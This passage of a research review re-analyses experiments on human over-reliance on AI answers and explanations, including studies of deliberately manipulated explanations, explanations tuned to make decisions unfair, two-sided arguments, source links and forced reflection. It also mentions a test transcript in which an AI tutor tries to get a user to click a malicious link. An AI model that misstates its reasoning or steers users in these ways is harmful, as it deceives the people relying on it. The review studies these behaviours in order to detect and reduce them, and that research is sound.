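- GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels, and such ratings track human error rates only loosely. Random mistakes in sorting would tend to make the easy and hard groups look more alike, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one. The danger is a systematic mistake, for example if GPT-4o rated questions as easy when their wrong options looked silly.
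- The researchers removed the explanations that a language model had scored as least convincing, after checking them by hand. The remaining ones are more persuasive than Llama's ordinary output. But a weak argument is more likely on an easy question, so the filter may have reduced the effect of difficulty.
- The first version of the paper, from February 2026, treated a participant's ratings as independent of one another in the difficulty analysis. The current version corrects for this. It does not correct for differences between questions, which matter more here because difficulty is a property of the question.

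The contrast between easy questions and the rest is probably too large to be explained by these weaknesses. It supports only the conclusion that people were much more doubtful about a wrong answer and its explanation when the question was easy. We don't know whether they were any better at finding the flaw in the explanation.

### What the reversal on hard questions can mean

On hard questions, people trusted manipulated explanations slightly more than honest ones, by 0.20 points. The paper calls this counterintuitive and treats it as a sign of how dangerous such explanations are. A difference of this size would result if one person in five rated the manipulated explanations one point higher and everyone else rated both kinds the same. It was statistically significant in the February analysis (p = 0.016), which corresponds to a plausible range of roughly 0.04 to 0.36.

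That range treats the questions as fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 hard questions had manipulated explanations and another 20 had honest ones, and that average trust varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The choice of questions alone would then give the difference between the two sets a standard error of about 0.25 points. A different selection of hard questions could easily have produced a small gap in the usual direction.

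The mix of subjects could also produce the reversal. Mathematics and the social sciences each had about five ratings of manipulated explanations for every rating of an honest one, while the other subjects had about five for every two. The honest explanations on hard questions may therefore have covered a different mix of subjects from the manipulated ones. Mean trust in honest explanations ranged from 4.56 in business to 5.04 in the social sciences, a difference more than twice the size of the reversal.

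If the reversal is real, it may have arisen because hard exam questions are often hard precisely when a wrong option looks better than the right one. People who already favour that option will find an argument for it agreeable and an argument for the correct answer suspicious, which would explain why trust in honest explanations fell on hard questions. The reversal would then come from people's prior beliefs, and a group that answered the questions on their own would have shown whether people already favoured the wrong options. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because when the key is wrong, the "manipulated" explanation may argue for the correct answer.

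Differences in style may also explain part of the gap. The paper formally defines honest explanations as having no persuasive framing, but it describes both kinds of explanation in the experiment as following the same template. If the definition is accurate, part of the gap at every level of difficulty comes from the framing rather than from whether the answer is right.

The reversal is weak evidence that people find manipulated explanations more trustworthy than honest ones on hard questions. A firmer result, and still a worrying one, is that their average ratings for the two were nearly the same on medium and hard questions.

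### Whether errors on easy questions cost more trust

If people notice mistakes mainly on easy questions, they should lose more trust in an AI that errs on those than in one that errs on hard questions. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with bird photographs and an AI that gave no explanations.

The 225 participants in the analysis sorted 26 birds into nine categories, such as sparrow and gull. For each bird, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. Lu and colleagues made the AI wrong on five of the first 16 birds. For one group, these were birds people tend to be confident about, and for the other, the researchers picked them at random. The last ten birds were of medium difficulty, and the AI was right about all of them. The researchers then compared how much the two groups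 still relied on the AI.

Participants agreed with the AI less on the last ten birds if they had seen it fail on birds they were likely to be sure of (p = 0.031). These participants also reported less trust in it, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Both effects were small, with the choice of birds accounting for about 2% of the variation in agreement and 1.5% in trust. The choice of birds made no significant difference to how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, which is a reason for caution.

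The experiment was a fairly weak test of the idea because half of the first 16 birds were ones that people tend to be confident about, so a random choice of five would include two or three of them. A comparison with five errors on difficult birds would probably have shown a larger difference. Lu and colleagues also inferred participants' confidence, rather than asking about it, from how much 179 other people agreed on each bird when working alone. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of their biographies in much the same way.

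People probably use the questions they can answer to judge the AI on the ones they can't. Of the eight birds that people could judge well, the AI was right about only about three in the group that saw errors on familiar birds, compared with five or six in the other group. Its overall accuracy was the same in both groups, but the first group had more reason to doubt it. That group then doubted the AI on ten birds where it was always right, so correctly noticing its errors led to under-reliance.

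The results of Fan and colleagues fit only partly. Their participants trusted wrong answers to easy questions less, but this distrust did not carry over to the next question. Anthis and colleagues, in an experiment with diagrams, found no detectable difference between errors on simple and complex items. The three studies measured different things: agreement with later answers, trust in the next explanation, and bids to use the AI again. A single noticed error may do little, while five errors among the few questions a person can judge may be enough to change their behaviour.

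This matters for ordinary use because real systems make more of their mistakes on hard questions. Users may therefore find almost no errors in the answers they can check, and have little reason to doubt the ones they can't.

### Explanations adjusted with a model of human behaviour

In the exam-question experiment, the manipulated explanations always came with wrong answers, so the effect of the explanations alone remains unknown. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) kept the AI's answers the same and changed only the explanations.

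Li and Yin used four tasks: judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. The explanations showed how much each piece of information, such as a person's age or a word in the text, counted towards the AI's answer. Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people who saw various such explanations. They then trained a model that predicted those decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task, and used it to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision while still appearing to support the AI's answer.

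These explanations are incorrect in that they misstate how the AI reached its answer. The answer itself may be right or wrong, and the numbers shown next to it are based on what will influence the reader.

In the first test, the researchers adjusted explanations to try to make people's decisions less fair. On the income task, for example, they tried to get people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. Compared with explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, the adjusted explanations significantly increased the difference between groups in how often people wrongly said "yes" on the income and reoffending tasks. They also significantly increased the difference in how often people wrongly said "no" on the task about biased texts. On toxic texts, the effect was only marginally significant.

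The second test used the same technique to help people, adjusting explanations to steer them toward the decision that a statistical method recommended after combining the AI's answer with human judgement. People who saw the adjusted explanations made significantly more accurate decisions about income, reoffending and biased texts than people who saw the standard ones, but not about toxic texts. An explanation can therefore be false about the AI and still improve decisions, which supports Fok and Weld's point that faithfulness matters little for a single decision.

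Participants rated the adjusted explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. But each participant saw only one type, so they had nothing to compare it with, and the researchers did not ask whether anything looked wrong. The ratings do show that manipulation can change people's decisions without lowering their opinion of the explanations, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would probably miss the manipulation.

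Results on the toxicity task suggest that difficulty may matter. People who saw standard explanations were already more than 80% accurate on it, and Li and Yin suggest that this left little room for improvement. The evidence of harm was also weakest on this task. Perhaps explanations of either kind have less influence when people can judge a case for themselves, which would fit the low trust in manipulated explanations on easy exam questions. But the four tasks differ in much more than difficulty, and the groups who saw adjusted explanations of toxic texts were the smallest in each test, with 65 and 46 people. A proper test would use easy and hard cases of the same task and adjust the explanations equally strongly for both.

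## Helping users catch errors in problems they cannot solve

People who can't solve a problem can't check an AI's answer against their own, so they need another way to spot errors. Researchers have tried giving them arguments against the answer, links to sources, a second candidate answer, or time to think before the answer appears. Any of these could reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. To judge these methods, we need to know whether they raise sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or only change acceptance bias (c, which is more negative when people accept answers more readily).

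### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues built their experiment around people in this position. They recruited high school graduates, who had studied enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but would struggle to solve entrance-exam problems themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger pool. The five groups of 25 saw either the answer alone or the answer with one kind of explanation. In this table, the last two columns come from applying the usual formulas to the group averages:

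| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

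In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read two-sided explanations separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read traces, and the two groups had the same accuracy. The two-sided group accepted fewer answers overall. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it accepted about seven fewer wrong answers than the trace group and about seven fewer right ones. These figures don't support the abstract's description of two-sided explanations as the only kind that genuinely improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

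Palod and colleagues base the claim on a comparison with people who saw no explanation, writing that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the group with summaries did so too, and the group with traces accepted far more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, however, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided ones.

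None of these differences is well established. The results section contains no significance tests, and each group made only about 200 judgements. If we treat those judgements as independent, the gain in d′ from two-sided explanations over the bare answer is 0.38 (95% interval about −0.1 to 0.9). The interval for the difference between traces and two-sided explanations extends about 0.5 in either direction. So the experiment gives some reason to think explanations help people who can't solve the problem, but it can't show which kind helps most.

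If traces and two-sided explanations give equal sensitivity, the better choice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, people with traces would judge 72% of the answers correctly, and people with two-sided explanations 66%. Someone who accepted everything would judge 90% correctly but catch no errors. Two-sided explanations make more sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

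Participants' answers about whether the explanation had helped them offer a clue to how a long, hesitant trace might help users. Those who found the trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the AI's answers and were right 55.8% of the time. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. These figures imply that about 56% of the traces rated unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of those rated helpful. A trace that is hard to follow may therefore be a weak sign that the AI's answer is wrong. But participants were asked about helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

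With two-sided explanations, the pattern reversed. People were right 64.0% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. This is the paper's best evidence for two-sided explanations, because people judged more accurately when they felt they had understood something.

### An earlier test of two-sided explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had tested the same idea on factual claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each of their 80 online workers judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool others. The workers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and the third saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT judged the claim true or false and gave reasons. The fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing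 that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the Wikipedia passages and the same kind of ChatGPT paragraph as the third group.

ChatGPT's one-sided explanations gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was correct and claims where it was wrong, including for groups that never saw the verdict.

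| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Here d′ and c are calculated by counting a person as accepting ChatGPT's verdict whenever their own answer matched it. d′ is above zero in the first row because the claims ChatGPT got right were also somewhat easier for people.

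Replacing the one-sided explanation with arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong, and lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Because d′ barely changed (0.74 to 0.76), the two-sided explanations mostly made people follow ChatGPT's verdict less often, without making them better at judging it. Si and colleagues similarly describe the result as a trade-off.

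Two-sided explanations lowered accuracy overall because ChatGPT was usually right. Judging by the figures, people who saw arguments for both sides judged about 69% of all the claims correctly, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one-sided explanations. If ChatGPT had been wrong half the time, as the AI was in the exam-problem study, two-sided explanations would have led to slightly higher accuracy.

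One of the false claims shows why readers found it hard to choose between the two sides. The claim is that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeats that he ranks third, and its argument against puts him fifth. Two-sided explanations are good at showing where the disagreement is, which would help someone who could look up the ranking. Readers in the experiment had only the two paragraphs, so they couldn't check which number was right.

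People who judged correctly from two-sided explanations often had an easier clue, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side and both paragraphs supported the same answer. Participants mentioned this agreement in 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their judgements. The clue depends on the model being bad at arguing for falsehoods, and these explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. A newer model would probably argue convincingly for either side more often, so two-sided explanations would help less as models improve.

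### Sources and visible contradictions

With the Wikipedia passages, people in that experiment had a higher d′ and less readiness to accept than with the one-sided explanation, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of 1.0. Most users won't read ten passages to check one sentence. Kim and colleagues tested a less demanding version, in which some of Theta's answers came with three clickable links. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real pages that were relevant to the question and mostly accurate.

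| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A change in general readiness to accept answers can't do both, so this is a gain in sensitivity (d′). Kim and colleagues tested for it appropriately, by checking whether links affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002). People with links still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the links made people more likely to accept answers overall but did not improve d′.

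When participants had links and no explanation, they clicked a link on only about 28% of questions. If the links had no effect on the other questions, agreement with wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 points where people clicked. That is plausible, since a page with the right figure would show them that the answer was wrong. People also spent longer on wrong answers when they had links (1.39 minutes, up from 0.89), and 45 participants wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted Theta.

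Links can also persuade people who never open them. Some participants wrote that simply having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave none. Those habits would hurt people using a system that cites irrelevant or invented pages. The result therefore applies to good sources, and to questions whose answers somebody has published. The high school graduates could not have looked up whether a particular step in an integral was valid unless a page happened to contain the whole problem.

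People can notice that an explanation contradicts itself without knowing the answer or getting outside help, just as they can see that a maze path crosses a wall. Si and colleagues' experiment included the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this claim false, but wrote in its explanation that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. When participants who saw one-sided explanations correctly disagreed with ChatGPT, self-contradiction was the reason in 40.7% of cases.

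The results for Theta's three self-contradicting explanations are less encouraging. Participants accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones. But the comparison with no explanation is more relevant, because it shows whether a visibly flawed explanation leaves people better off. Averaged over answers with and without links, people who saw no explanation accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time, only 3.5 points more often than people who saw a self-contradicting one, a difference well within chance. The contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect and done little more.

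We also can't calculate a d′ for contradictions, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. Capable models sometimes write a clumsy or inconsistent argument for a correct answer, so people who treat every inconsistency as proof of a wrong answer would reject some correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest software that highlights contradictions as a promising direction, but it would need testing on right answers too.

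### A second suggestion, or a smaller question

When an AI's confidence is low, it could show its two most likely answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the questions where the model was least confident. The questions covered graduate-level science, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. In one condition, people saw two candidate answers with a brief explanation of each. In another, the model split the question into about nine subtasks and answered them, and people helped with those where its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the results into a final answer.

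| Correct answers | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| With subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213). The paper treats this difference as evidence of over-reliance. It may be, but the published intervals suggest a plausible range of roughly −2 to 26 points for the difference of about 12, which includes zero.

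How people used the suggestions is stronger evidence of over-reliance. They adopted one 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were correct 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right, while those who rejected both were correct 28.9% of the time. The researchers also read the individual questions and found that people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

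People adopted suggestions more often when the AI was right, so they had some ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. No group saw only the AI's first choice, so it is unknown whether the second answer contributed to this ability. The same reading of the questions suggests that the format worked best where it made checking easy, for instance by pointing to one hypothesis that people could test against a long story. This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments.

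Subtasks helped with neither right nor wrong answers, so they avoided the imbalance between the two. Overall accuracy was 26.3% with subtasks, 28.4% for people alone and 38.3% with two suggestions. The effect of subtasks varied widely by type of question. On factual questions that required several separate lookups, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without. On 12 graduate-level science questions, it was right 8% of the time with subtasks and 50% without.

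The answers to all 17 questions about deceptive assistants were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to report it. Splitting a problem this way relies on the AI understanding the problem, which is risky when the purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes.

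Sensitivity and acceptance bias don't really apply to subtasks, since people never judge the AI's answer to the whole question. Instead, the model uses their contributions to write an answer. A fairer test of the idea might let people assemble the final answer themselves.

### When an ordinary explanation is enough

Cohen and colleagues found that the same kind of help can work on one task and fail on another. In their three-step experiment with visual pattern puzzles, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. On trials where people had first disagreed with the AI, the explanations did not noticeably change either sensitivity or acceptance. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

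The LSAT experiment, in which the AI was right on six of the ten questions, had a very different result.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

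ChatGPT-5's explanations improved the results in the first two columns by at least 20 points each. As with Theta's links, students being more willing to accept answers can't explain this, so they must have become better at judging the answers, solving the questions, or both. They were also more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. People working with an AI rarely outperform it.

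This is the largest gain in sensitivity from any of these remedies, and it came from a plain one-sided explanation. It also conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations of LSAT answers made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that a modern model writes clearer arguments, so a careful reader can see the gaps in them. But the experiment included only four wrong answers. If one of them had an explanation so poor that everyone saw through it, that alone would have added about 18 points to the second column, nearly the whole gain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests that one of the two is a copying mistake.

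Cohen and colleagues offer another reason for the contrast between the tasks. LSAT questions and their explanations are both verbal, so a reader can compare the argument with the text. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to translate it back into shapes and positions. The explanations probably differed in quality too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the puzzle explanations, but it solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles and sometimes had trouble counting the shapes.

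In a separate experiment with 100 students, the puzzles came with one of several kinds of help. People who saw Claude's explanations correctly solved only 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities for each option. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities came from a different AI that made different mistakes. Showing an AI's confidence can only alert people to errors that the AI makes with low confidence, and probabilities helped much less on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

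### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) popularized this idea with an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient, with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The researchers call these three requirements cognitive forcing functions.

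When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, forced reflection reduced agreement with it from 64% to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forced reflection removed less than half of the harm. Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forced reflection and 56% without it.

Overall accuracy did not improve, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those meals with forced reflection, down from about 72%. If we treat these figures as acceptance rates, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, while c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2. So forced reflection probably improved sensitivity somewhat as well as making people less accepting. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but it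 is more favourable to forced reflection than the flat overall accuracy suggests. However, people could judge these meals reasonably well without help, and thirty seconds of thought is less useful to someone who has no idea how to begin.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) had 400 people answer LSAT questions or estimate quantities from images. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The advice came with a warning about relying on it, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, as we would expect if they mainly made people accept less advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting the advice.

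*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes two further results. In a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three ways of forcing people to reflect failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who reported little enjoyment of effortful thinking, who presumably need prompting most. In another experiment, people who saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them least. A complete solution gives people more to check, which may matter more than making them think.

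### Whether the remedies work at different levels of difficulty

Almost none of these experiments compared easy items with hard ones. Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to be misleading, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people got wrong, and Cohen and colleagues picked challenging puzzles and LSAT questions. The two-suggestion and subtask conditions covered only questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Researchers have tested forced reflection on meals, logic questions and psychiatric cases, but these tasks differ in far more than difficulty. A remedy that works in these settings might work just as well on easy questions, or do harm there.

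The exam-problem study is a partial exception. Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it given more time, or could not solve it. These are the shares of AI answers they then judged correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
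| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

On problems they couldn't solve, people who saw only the answer did no better than chance. Every kind of explanation helped, with traces adding 12 points and two-sided explanations adding 10. On problems where people thought they knew the answer, they did best when shown only the answer, and 16 to 18 points worse with traces or two-sided explanations. Perhaps a text full of doubts and objections helps people who have nothing else to go on, but unsettles those who were already right.

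If this pattern is real, it is closer to the maze result, where explanations helped most on hard items, than to the biography result. It also suggests showing objections only to people who say they need them. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident they can solve a problem. Their figures support this for people who thought they might solve it with more time. For people who could not solve it at all, traces gave slightly higher accuracy than two-sided explanations and slightly lower false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9%).

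The samples are too small to rely on. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind each percentage, but 61.5% and 76.9% would match 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13. Even with 100 judgements per group, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Some people who were sure of an answer will also have been mistaken.

The procedure also changed with familiarity. People who said they knew the answer had to choose their own before seeing the AI's, while everyone else saw the AI's answer immediately. Two-sided explanations and traces may have done badly with the first group because people knew the subject, because they had already answered, or because of chance in a dozen or so judgements.
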